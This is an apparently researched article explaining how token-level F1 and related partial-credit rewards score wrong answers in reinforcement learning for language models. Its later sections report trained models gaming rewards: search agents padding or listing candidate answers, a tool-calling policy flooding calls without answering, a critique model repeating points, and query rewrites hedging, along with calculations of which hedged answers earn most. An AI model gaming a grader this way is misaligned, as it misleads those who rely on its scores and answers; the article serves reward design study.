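# Partial-credit rewards such as token-level F1 in reinforcement learning for language models, and how they reward wrong answers

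## Background: training language models on graded scores

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores. The model answers a prompt, a scoring rule assigns the answer a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Many developers use a binary reward, which is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else. Others use a graded, or partial-credit, reward, which can also take values in between. A common choice for question answering is token-level F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer (the gold answer). A common choice for code is the pass rate, the share of a problem's unit tests that a program passes.

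A graded reward gives points to some wrong answers. If the gold answer is "George Washington" and the model writes "George Bush", the two answers share one of their two words, so F1 is 0.5. Whether those points do harm depends on the training algorithm, because a reward of 0.5 can raise an answer's probability in one setting and lower it in another.

### From a reward to an update

Researchers call the model under training the policy. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y. A rollout is one complete output sampled from this distribution, including any reasoning, searches or tool calls before the answer.

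Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all outputs of π(y | x) · r(y). The usual way to raise a quantity in machine learning is to differentiate it, but the scoring rule is typically a piece of code with no useful derivative. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting that into the sum gives an expression that sampling can estimate:

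gradient of expected reward = average over rollouts of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make output y more probable. The reward only multiplies this term, so any rule that produces a number can serve as the reward in training, including a word-overlap count.

In practice the algorithms subtract a reference value, the baseline b, from the reward first. The difference is the advantage, and the update becomes:

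gradient = average over rollouts of A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x), where A(y) = r(y) − b

Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, under this formula, a positive multiplier makes the output more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the rollout makes the estimate much less noisy. It leaves the average update unchanged, because the extra term averages to zero, but it changes the updates for individual rollouts. An answer with a reward of 0.5 becomes more probable if the baseline is 0.3 and less probable if it is 0.7, whether or not the answer is correct, because the formula has no term for correctness.

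The common algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. REINFORCE, the oldest, can use an average of rewards over the batch or a moving average over training. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each token.

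GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for one prompt, uses their average reward as the baseline, and divides by their standard deviation:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of four rollouts with a binary reward and one correct answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, which matters for graded scores. Multiplying every reward in the group by ten, or by a tenth, doesn't change the advantages. As Lambert points out, the division also gives extra weight to prompts where the rewards barely vary, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out for that reason.

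When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, including those in the reasoning steps and search queries before the answer. A positive advantage therefore reinforces every step in the rollout, good or bad.

### Why designers give partial credit

If all four rollouts in the group are wrong, a binary reward gives each a score of 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The group takes as much computation as any other but has no effect on the model. The advantages are also 0 when all four rollouts are right, but this matters less because the model can already do the task.

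All-wrong groups are common on hard prompts. If a model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G independent rollouts is all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, a group of four is all wrong about 81% of the time. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, counted such groups while training Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on the grade-school arithmetic problems of the GSM8K benchmark, with groups of four. Of 800 logged groups, 54.75% were all wrong and another 14.5% were all right, so more than two thirds provided no learning signal.

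That is far more than expected from the model's average accuracy, since a 25% success rate on every prompt would make only about 32% of groups uniform. The difference arises because success rates vary between prompts. In a separate measurement with groups of two, the model never produced a correct answer on 57.5% of prompts and always did on 22.5%. Averaged over seven runs, this form of training raised test accuracy from 25.5% to only 28.4%.

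A graded reward avoids this problem by giving wrong answers different scores. Four wrong answers scored by word overlap might receive 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0. Because the scores differ, the model is updated. The first two are above the mean of 0.175, so the update makes those answers more probable, although both are wrong. The hope is that this moves the model toward a right answer.

The case for grading looks strongest for small models. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, argue that a small model is initially less likely to produce the behaviour that the reward should select, so training depends more on how informative the reward is. But partial credit is only one possible remedy for silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward. Nie and colleagues kept the binary reward, which gives wrong answers no credit.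 They reached 81.7% by doubling the group size to eight, and 73.8% with groups of four by replacing the group mean with a fixed reference value.

### What graded rewards measure

Word overlap, as in F1, is one of four common bases for partial credit. Another is the share of unit tests a program passes. Each test runs the program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. A program that passes seven of ten tests can receive 0.7, whereas a binary reward would give it 0.

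A third kind of graded score is based on numerical closeness. In *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026) trained models on GSM8K with 4.0 points for the right number and 1.5 for a number within 10% of it. A missing or unreadable answer lost half a point.

The last kind adds up points for separate criteria listed in a rubric. Lambert classes rubrics as a form of AI feedback in which a language model grades the output against a list written for each prompt. Simple rules can award such points too. For example, Chawla and colleagues' reward gives points for the number, plus up to 1.5 for correct formatting, 1.0 for marking off the final answer and 1.0 for showing more than four calculation steps. They calculate that a correct answer with no formatting and no visible steps earns 4.1. By the same arithmetic, a wrong number within 10% of the right one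 earns 5.0 if the presentation is perfect, so a wrong answer to a grade-school word problem can outscore a correct one.

All of these scores are proxy rewards, which training maximises in place of what the designer wants. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) contrast the proxy with a ground truth reward, which would define the intended behaviour exactly but is rarely available. A reward error is any output on which the two disagree. The best-known consequence is reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, while real performance stays poor.

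Binary rewards are also proxies. Exact match, the binary score for question answering, rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and a program can pass every unit test and still contain a bug. Partial credit adds a different kind of error by giving points to outputs that nobody would call correct. These errors do not necessarily make a graded reward bad. Shang and colleagues prove that some reward errors have almost no effect on training and that others speed it up, depending on what the policy was already likely to produce.

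### How F1 became a training reward

Reading comprehension researchers first used F1 to evaluate systems. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released *SQuAD*, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. They reported two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match counts the predictions that equal one of the gold answers. F1, the harmonic mean of word precision and word recall, gives credit for words shared with a gold answer.

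Human readers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of their mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". In this setting, partly matching answers were usually right, so F1 was useful because it gave them credit that exact match denied.

Reading systems of the time learned by minimizing cross-entropy loss, which rewarded them for putting high probability on the exact start and end positions of the gold answer. Developers could not simply replace this loss with the evaluation metrics, exact match and F1, because neither has a usable derivative. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey, gives this as the reason some researchers turned to reinforcement learning.

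In *DCN+*, Xiong, Zhong and Socher (2017) argued for a graded reward using a question about great basketball teams, whose gold answer is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017". "Warriors" is also correct, but the cross-entropy loss treats it no better than "history", a word from the same sentence. They therefore used the F1 of a sampled answer as the reward and the F1 of the model's top-choice answer as the baseline. They kept the cross-entropy loss as well, because they found the policy extremely hard to learn without it. Removing the combined objective lowered exact match by only 0.7 points and F1 by 1.0.

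*R3* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) used F1 to train a component that chooses which passage to read. The reward was 2 if the answer extracted from the passage matched the gold answer exactly, the F1 score if the two only shared some words, and −1 if they shared none. The published algorithm subtracts no baseline, so a single shared word was enough to make that choice of passage more probable. However, an exact match received more than twice the reward of any partial match, and training sampled only passages that contained the gold answer, which limited how bad a rewarded choice could be.

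In *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2017) worried that F1 training penalized near misses too heavily. They considered a model that samples "champion Denver Broncos" when its top choice is "Denver Broncos", the gold answer. The sample is acceptable, but it scores below the baseline, so the update makes it less likely. They proposed comparing the two answers and always reinforcing the one with the higher F1. Under that rule, no answer receives a negative advantage, and when both answers are wrong, the one that overlaps more with the gold answer becomes more likely.

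The closest forerunner of present-day systems is *Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues at Google, 2017), which trained an agent to rewrite *Jeopardy!* clues before passing them to a question-answering system that it could not alter. The reward was the token-level F1 of the returned answer, and the baseline was the average reward over rewrites of the same clue. The full system scored 11.4 F1 points higher than the question-answering system alone. The researchers reported that the policy often collapsed onto a single poor strategy, and they added a term to the objective that favours varied outputs. Later work on query rewriting used similar rewards. *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation* (2018) used token-level F1, and *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning* (2020)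 used character-level F1.

In 2025 F1 returned as a reward for search agents, language models that write their own search queries and read the results before answering. Jayadas and colleagues describe three of them. Search-R1 uses exact match alone. ReSearch uses F1, but gives 0.1 to a properly formatted answer that shares no words with the gold answer. R1-Searcher compares the two scores and favors F1, though later comparisons disagree. Xiong and Hu also trained their 2017 readers with a cross-entropy loss, which kept pulling the model towards the gold answer whatever F1 rewarded. The search agents learn only from a single reward on the final answer, so nothing else in training counteracts the credit F1 gives to wrong answers.

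## How token-level F1 scores an answer, and which wrong answers it pays

Token-level F1 compares an answer with the gold answer as two unordered collections of words, without using the question. Every word has the same weight, so a word that decides whether the answer is right counts no more than a purely grammatical one.

### The computation

The usual rules come from SQuAD. As *BOS Summary* (2026) sets them out, the scoring program converts both texts to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. Then it counts words. Let p be the number of words in the answer, g the number in the gold answer, and c the number they share:

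precision = c/p, recall = c/g

Their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), simplifies to:

F1 = 2c/(p + g)

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward for its search agent in this form. If the two texts share no words, the score is 0.

Implementations differ in how they count repeated words. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a word only as often as it appears in both texts, so "Paris Paris Paris" against the gold answer "Paris" has one shared word and scores 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, define the overlap over sets of words, which ignore repeats. Taken literally, their definition gives "Paris Paris Paris" a score of 1.0.

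Many datasets list several gold answers for a question. The program computes F1 against each and keeps the highest score, so a longer list can raise the result. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) scored predictions from three reading systems both against a single gold answer and against the full list, which had three answers on average. Using the full list raised each system's average F1 by about 7.5 points.

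Exact match applies the same normalisation before comparing the two texts. Cover exact match is looser and gives a score of 1 if the gold answer appears anywhere in the model's answer. Song and colleagues evaluated their agent with it. Jayadas and colleagues report it as a lenient third measure beside the other two, and define it on strings of characters, so a gold answer of "2" counts as found in "1972".

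Suppose the question asks when Albert Einstein was born and the gold answer is "14 March 1879", so g = 3.

| Answer | Correct? | p | c | F1 | Exact match | Cover exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 | yes | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| March 14, 1879 | yes | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| He was born on 14 March 1879 | yes | 7 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 3/14/1879 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
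| 15 March 1879 | no | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| March 1880 | no | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1955 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 handles the second row better than the other two measures because it ignores word order. But it scores the wrong date "15 March 1879" higher than a full sentence containing the right date. The correct answer "3/14/1879" scores zero, the same as "1955", the year Einstein died. The scorer deletes the slashes, which leaves the single word "3141879", and that matches nothing in the reference answer.

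### What one wrong word costs

When the answer is as long as the gold answer, p equals g and the formula reduces to c/g. Changing one word lowers c from g to g − 1, so an answer with a single wrong word scores:

F1 = (g − 1)/g

Replacing one word of a g-word gold answer with a wrong word lowers F1 by 1/g, whichever word is replaced. A single decisive error therefore lowers the score less when the gold answer is longer. The wrong answer scores 0 if the gold answer has one word, 0.5 if it has two, 0.67 if it has three, and 0.9 if it has ten.

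Leaving a word out lowers the score even less than replacing it. An otherwise perfect answer that drops one word scores 2(g − 1)/(2g − 1), a loss of 1/(2g − 1), because its precision stays perfect. Adding a word to a perfect answer lowers the score by 1/(2g + 1). Dropping or adding "not" can therefore reverse an answer's meaning with only a small loss when the answer is long. Even in a short answer, much of the score remains. If the gold answer is "not guilty", the answer "guilty" scores 2/(1 + 2) = 0.67. The formula is symmetric, so "not guilty" also scores 0.67 against a gold answer of "guilty". Cover exact match gives "not guilty" the full score of 1 in that case because it contains "guilty". Inserting "not" into a ten-word statement leaves a score of 0.95.

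Gold answers to factual questions tend to be short. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from Telugu quiz questions, with gold answers that average 2.4 words both in Telugu and in English translation. If the gold answer is two or three words long, an answer of the same length with one wrong word earns half or two-thirds of the full reward.

The score also depends on how the answer is split into tokens. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) scores Chinese and Japanese answers by character and warns that their F1 scores are not comparable with those in other languages. For example, the Chinese names of the provinces Hunan and Hubei each have two characters and share the first, so confusing the two provinces scores 0.5 in Chinese but 0 in English.

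### Credit for wrong answers

Wan and colleagues compared F1 with the verdicts of a language model, Gemini Flash, on 1,176 pairs of questions and answers. F1 gave 0.67 to three wrong answers: "June 3, 1943" for a composer born on 2 June 1943, "June 16, 1909" for a director born on June 16, 1911, and "Laurel McGraw Wagner" for an illustrator whose first name was Lauren. They list such cases but don't report how often they occur.

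In all three cases, one word determines whether the answer is correct, and the others are easy to get. A date with the wrong day can still match the month and year. Similarly, "40 million people" scores 0.67 against "12 million people", even though it gets the requested number wrong. With names, the question may supply the shared word. If a model is asked whom George Washington married, answering "Mary Washington", his mother's name, scores 0.5 against "Martha Washington", while just repeating "Washington" scores 0.67.

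Longer answers give wrong answers more room to get partial credit. Bulian and colleagues found a SQuAD question about two classes of computational problem whose gold answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The prediction "P is not equal to NP" is a different statement and a wrong answer, but it shares five of the six words and scores about 0.83. Another of their examples asks what, besides sunny days, is typical of Southern California's weather. The gold answer is "infrequent rain", and "rain" scores 0.67.

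F1 ignores token order, so some wrong answers get full marks. "France beat Germany" scores 1.0 when the correct answer is "Germany beat France". Wan and colleagues report a case from algebra in which a model named the integers modulo 2 instead of the even integers. The two are written with the same symbols in a different order, so the model's answer scored 1.0.

Exact match rejects all of these wrong answers except where normalisation removes the difference from the correct one. Deleting punctuation removes decimal points and minus signs, so "1.5 million" becomes identical to "15 million", and "-5" to "5". Deleting articles turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis". F1 makes the same errors because it uses the same normalised text. These errors are rarer than the others, and a scorer that treats numbers separately would avoid most of them.

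### Credit denied to correct answers

The opposite error, a good answer that scores 0, is easier to notice because a developer will see it when reading the model's outputs. Some of these zeros come from formatting. Wan and colleagues report a score of 0 for "Second" against "2", for "1,472 kilometres" against "1472 km", and for "56,000" against "56000". The last is odd, because the SQuAD rules delete the comma, which makes the two numbers match. Their code probably replaces punctuation with a space, which would split the number into "56" and "000". Under that variant the correct date "3/14/1879" becomes three words, two of which match, so it scores 0.67, the same as the wrong "15 March 1879". The way the normaliser handles punctuation can therefore determine whether a correct answer scores 0 or the same as a near miss.

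Aliases are harder to fix. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about the former name of Beijing. The gold answers included "Peking", and a model answered "Jicheng", an older name that is also correct but gets an F1 of 0. "B. R. Ambedkar" shares one word in three with "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and scores 0.33, half the score of "Laurel McGraw Wagner", which names the wrong person.

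Kamalloo and colleagues sorted 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had rejected. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as a gold answer in different words. Another 20.6% answered questions for which the dataset listed only some of the many valid answers, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the gold answer, such as "July 4, 1960" for "1960". Most of the remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions and from gold answers that were themselves wrong. F1 gives many of these answers partial credit, but a more detailed answer can also share no words with the gold answer. Akkiraju and colleagues describe a question about which regions of India cyclones often hit, with the gold answer "the East coastal regions". A model listed the four states on that coast and scored 0.

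Token-level F1 also marks down correct answers that contain extra words. An answer with all g gold words plus e extra ones scores 2g/(2g + e). Kamalloo and colleagues cite "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", where the gold answer is "1995". After normalisation, the answer has six extra words and scores 0.25. A concise g-word answer with one wrong word scores (g − 1)/g, so a wordy correct answer scores lower than that when e exceeds 2g/(g − 1). For the three-word date, this takes four extra words, such as "He was born on". For a ten-word gold answer, it takes three.

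### How well F1 agrees with human judgement

Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 human ratings of answers to SQuAD questions, leaving out exact matches. Raters saw the question, the passage, the gold answer and the system's answer. They accepted the system's answer if it conveyed at least the same information as the gold answer and added nothing misleading. They accepted 55% of the answers. Counting an answer as correct when its F1 passed 0.5 matched the raters' verdict on 76% of the test examples, and tuning the cutoff raised this to 83%. A small language model trained on the ratings reached 90%.

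Bulian and colleagues report that the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable answers was similar across the range of F1 scores above zero, and conclude that the score gives a "false impression of graduality". Most of its agreement with the raters would then come from separating answers with some overlap from answers with none. If an answer at 0.8 is hardly more likely to be right than one at 0.4, the extra 0.4 of reward is a poor measure of correctness, although such differences are the reason for choosing a graded reward. The finding calls for some caution because these systems copied their answers from a passage, and their near misses were often the right phrase cut a word too early or too late.

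Later studies used models that write their own answers, and agreement was lower. Kamalloo and colleagues had two annotators judge 1,490 answers from twelve systems to 301 questions, with a third to settle disagreements. InstructGPT, without examples in its prompt, had the lowest F1 at 27.5, while DPR, an older retrieval system, scored 52.3. But the annotators accepted 71.4% of InstructGPT's answers and only 58.8% of DPR's. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, labelled 1,288 answers from eight models on four reading datasets, with one annotator per answer. Akkiraju and colleagues had five native speakers of Telugu rate 400 answers from four models on a scale from 1 to 5.

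| Study | Measure of agreement with people | Exact match | F1 | Best automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues | Spearman, single answers | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | Kendall, ranking of systems | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pearson, single answers | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Akkiraju and colleagues | Spearman, single answers | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.86 |

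The rows use different kinds of coefficients, so the values can be compared only within a row. In each of the three rows with both scores, F1 agrees with people better than exact match does, and a language model acting as judge does far better than either. Ho and colleagues calculated their F1 coefficient after converting each score to a yes-or-no verdict with a cutoff of 0.5. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 lowered the coefficient to 0.24, and reducing it to 0.3 raised the coefficient only to 0.45.

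Much of the disagreement in these studies comes from style. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that take more than one step, Ho and colleagues measured an F1 of 26.1 for Mixtral 8x7B and 72.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Their best automatic judge accepted 84.6% of Mixtral's answers and 88.7% of Gemma's, a gap in correctness of only 4 points, compared with 47 in F1. Training on F1 would probably close most of the F1 gap by teaching the model to answer in as few words as the gold answer, so the correlations somewhat understate how well F1 would work as a reward. But training would not remove the credit F1 gives to wrong dates and names, which are already short.

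Lowering the cutoff so that wordy answers pass also lets false answers through. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested ROUGE-L, a relative of F1 that counts shared words only where they occur in the same order. They compared it with human labels on 900 answers from three models, tuning the cutoff separately for each model. The best cutoffs were between 0.03 and 0.07, which accept nearly any overlap. Even then, agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.35 to 0.47, compared with 0.81 between two human annotators. Of the 258 errors at those cutoffs, 195 were false answers accepted as correct.

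Overlap scores look much better when averaged over a whole test set, but a reward has to score one answer at a time. *CUS-QA* (2025) reports that several of these scores have correlations above 0.85 with human judgement when ranking systems on text questions, and weaker correlations on single answers. Averaging partly cancels the errors if the systems write in a similar style, which InstructGPT and DPR did not.

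Even the coefficients for single answers don't quite measure how well F1 works as a training reward. They pool answers to many different questions, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the correct rollouts in a group need to outscore the wrong ones. Under F1, the wrong answer "15 March 1879" outscores the correct answer "He was born on 14 March 1879".

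## What F1 and related scores reward when the model is unsure

F1 reaches its maximum of 1 only when an answer contains exactly the words of the gold answer, so a model that reliably produces the gold answer cannot raise its score by adding, dropping or changing a word.

Suppose a model is unsure between two answers and, over many questions of one kind, its first candidate is right half the time and its second 30% of the time. Training reinforces whichever way of answering gets the most reward on average across those questions. Under F1, that is often something other than giving the likelier answer.

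### Listing several candidates

Take a question whose gold answer is the name of a city. The model's best candidate, "Vienna", is right with probability p, and its second, "Graz", with probability q, which is no larger than p. (Both letters stand for probabilities here, not word counts.) Answering "Vienna" earns 1 if Vienna is right and 0 otherwise. The answer "Vienna Graz" has two words and shares one with the gold answer if either city is right, so its F1 is then 2 × 1/(2 + 1) = 2/3. On average:

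naming the likelier city earns p

naming both earns 2(p + q)/3

Naming both earns more when 2q > p, meaning the second candidate is more than half as likely as the first. At 50% and 30%, the pair earns 0.53 and the single name 0.50. At 60% and 20%, the pair still earns 0.53, but the single name earns 0.60.

If k cities are equally likely and one of them is certainly right, naming one city scores 1/k on average, while listing all of them scores 2/(k + 1). With three cities, the single guess averages 0.33 and the list scores 0.50. With ten, the scores are 0.10 and 0.18. The list never scores quite twice as much as the single guess, and its absolute advantage is largest, at 0.17, with two or three cities.

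The same reasoning extends to unequal probabilities and longer answers. Let the gold answer have g words and the model's answer m words, of which S match on average. The expected F1 is 2S/(m + g). Adding a new word that has probability r of being in the gold answer changes this to 2(S + r)/(m + g + 1), which is higher exactly when

r > S/(m + g)

The right-hand side is half the answer's expected F1 without the new word, so the word is worth adding if its chance of matching is higher than that. This rule is exact if all the possible gold answers have the same length. At an expected score of 0.9, a word needs more than a 45% chance of matching. At 0.2, anything above 10% is enough, so F1 encourages padding most on questions where the model's expected score is lowest.

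Small differences in wording can cancel the gain. "Vienna or Graz" counts as three words, because the normalisation deletes articles but keeps "or". It scores 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5 if either city is right, for an average of (p + q)/2, which can't exceed p. With three equally likely cities, listing them all still helps, since "Vienna, Graz or Linz" scores 0.40 and a single name scores 0.33 on average. Commas followed by a space don't lower the score. A slash reduces it to zero under the SQuAD rules, which turn "Vienna/Graz" into the single word "viennagraz".

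Expressing doubt in words scores lower on average than listing both possible answers. "Probably Vienna" scores 0.67 if Vienna is right and 0 if Graz is, whereas "Vienna Graz" scores 0.67 if either city is right. The table gives the average reward when the two cities are equally likely and one of them is right.

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Recall or cover exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
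| Vienna Graz | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Vienna or Graz | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Probably Vienna | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Guessing, and leaving words out

A model often knows part of an answer. If the correct answer is "Martha Washington", F1 gives 0.5 to the guess "Mary Washington" and 0 to "I don't know". F1 therefore favors this guess even when it has no chance of being right, whereas exact match gives both responses 0 and favors neither.

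The surname alone scores 0.67, so by the rule above a first name is worth adding only if the model assigns it a probability above one-third. Dates work the same way. If the model can supply the month and year but not the day, "March 1879" scores 0.80, while adding a random day scores about 0.68 on average. The model should therefore leave the day out unless it assigns one day a probability above 40%. Exact match gives "March 1879" zero, so it favours even a one-in-thirty guess at the day. F1 has the advantage of encouraging the more cautious answer on questions like these. But if two days are equally likely, the best answer under F1 is "14 15 March 1879", which scores 0.86 even though it isn't a valid date.

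These figures are calculated, not observed in trained models. They show which answers training would favour if the policy produced them, which it may rarely do. A policy-gradient method can reinforce only the outputs it samples, and a prompt that asks for one short answer makes lists uncommon. A model that sees the same question many times may also simply learn its gold answer. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), search agents trained on F1 write slightly longer answers than agents trained on exact match (an average length of 2.85 against 2.42), but the extra length may not come from lists.

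### Training on rewards that ignore extra words

Recall and cover exact match give the strongest incentive to list possible answers. Extra words never lower either score, so a word is worth adding even if it has only a small chance of matching.

*MaskSearch* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with a reward based half on correct formatting and half on token-level recall. The agent learned to add a lot of irrelevant information to its answers, which made them much longer, and a language model used as a judge marked fewer of them correct.

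The researchers then subtracted a penalty for length:

penalty = 0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × gold length)), with the logarithm kept between 0 and 4

Answers became much shorter, but the model switched to listing candidates within the shorter length. This is unsurprising, because the penalty is zero until the answer is more than eight times as long as the gold answer. When the gold answer is one word, a model can name eight one-word candidates without penalty. Naming sixteen brings a penalty of 0.2, but still raises the expected reward if the extra eight names add more than 20 percentage points to the chance of including the right one.

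This case is the closest to the listing calculation among those in which trained models exploited a reward, although the reward was recall, not F1. The researchers eventually used a binary verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model, as the answer reward. The resulting agent scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained on recall and 19.48 points higher than the one trained with the length penalty. Those margins are probably somewhat inflated, because a Qwen 72B model also scored the comparison.

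In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with a language model standing in for the search engine. They report switching the reward from exact match to F1 because, in preliminary experiments with exact match, the policy produced excessively long answers "to increase the chance of including the correct answer". Their exact-match reward was probably cover exact match, which accepts any answer that contains the correct one. Under strict exact match, adding anything other than articles or punctuation to a correct answer reduces its score from 1 to 0, so a policy that lists candidates earns less than one that guesses.

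Sun and colleagues define exact match only for their evaluation, which uses the strict version, and don't state which matching rule their preliminary reward used. The behaviour they describe is what cover exact match would produce. Another search-agent project, *LeTS* (2025), also chose F1 on the ground that exact match invites reward hacking, citing Song and colleagues' R1-Searcher. But Song and colleagues observed the long answers under cover exact match, so their finding is a good reason to avoid that version as a reward, but not the strict one.

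### Adding a charge for extra output

Unlike recall, F1 includes precision, which falls with every item that doesn't match. The clearest test of how much this matters comes from Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026). In *One Policy Is Enough*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions by calling tools that look up compounds or compute their properties. Each question comes with a reference sequence of two to six calls, 3.15 on average. They scored each rollout by comparing its calls with the reference calls, so F1 here counts tool calls rather than words. They trained with GRPO for 100 steps, in groups of five rollouts, and skipped their usual warm-up on worked examples so that the reward would be the only influence.

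| | Untrained model | Trained on recall | Trained on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of reference tools (%) | 86.2 | 98.3 | 90.0 |
| Precision (%) | 85.1 | 19.7 | 94.3 |
| Calls per question | – | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Episodes with no answer (%) | – | 97.0 | 0.0 |

When the reward was recall, the policy called almost every tool. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of episodes it ran out of calls without answering the question. The reward depended only on the calls, so the policy lost no reward by failing to answer. The untrained model had a precision of 85%, so training created this behaviour.

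Replacing recall with F1 was enough to prevent the model from making too many calls. Dariani and colleagues tried three rewards with a precision term, and all of them kept the number of calls within 0.1 of the reference average. F1 training also corrected Llama-3.1-8B, which made too many calls before training. Its precision rose from 36.7% to 95.3%, and its recall rose from 84.9% to 93.6%.

This result fits the rule for adding words. Once an agent scores about 0.9, another call is worth making only if it has at least a 45% chance of being in the reference sequence, and few unnecessary calls do. F1 discourages extra answers less in question answering. The better agents in the *ZEROSEARCH* comparison matched the gold answer exactly on only about 40% of questions, so on many questions the expected F1 must be low, which also lowers the threshold for adding a second candidate. The chemistry experiment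 shows that precision stops indiscriminate output, but it is weaker evidence about a model that is unsure between two plausible names.

Precision also fails if the scorer counts repeated items as separate matches. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge which of two responses is better and to explain the choice in written critiques. Part of the reward came from a language model that extracted the points in each critique and measured their overlap with the points in a human critique. In a preliminary check on 49 examples, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer and all points counted, recall matched human labels best, classifying 46 critiques correctly compared with 42 for F1. But a model trained on recall exploited the measure by writing an excessive number of critiques, and its benchmark results got worse.

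F1 worked for longer, but late in extended training the responses became very long, and the critique reward rose while accuracy at choosing the better response fell. The model had learned to repeat identical critiques, probably because copies inflate precision. If one of three points matches the human critique, precision is one-third, but writing the matching point five times raises it to five-sevenths. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. F1 may not be the only cause, because these runs also used a second trained model to predict the reward where no human critique existed. For word overlap, counting a word only as often as it appears in both texts is enough to stop repetition from inflating precision.

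### Hedging when the reward comes from a model

A reward can encourage hedging even without a reference answer. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries for a large short-video platform, using the last video the user watched as context. There is no gold rewrite, so the reward comes from the platform's own relevance model, which scores how well each rewrite fits videos that users clicked on and videos that they ignored. A rewrite does well if it scores high on the clicked videos relative to the ignored ones.

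During a pilot, the rewrites got longer each week and more of them reached the 30-token limit, while the reward kept improving. The model had learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to texts that shared words with a video, and the clicked videos covered a wider range of meanings than the ignored ones. Mentioning more meanings therefore raised the score for clicked videos and hardly changed it for the others. The limit hid part of the problem, because the relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens and anything after them did not affect the score.

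The fix was a small penalty for rewrites longer than 25 tokens and another for those cut off at the limit. Under the published settings, a rewrite that hits the limit loses about 3% of its reward. Wen and colleagues tested the change by training two models on the same week of data and evaluating both on the next. With the penalties, average length fell from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens, and the share of rewrites cut off fell from 82% to 38%. The relevance score for clicked videos, which doesn't include the penalties, rose from 0.374 to 0.394, so hedging wasn't the best way to earn the original reward. As with F1, the model gains more from covering another possibility than it loses by adding words, though this system uses a different reward and learned from pairs of better and worse rewrites instead of from advantages.

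### Summaries trained on ROUGE

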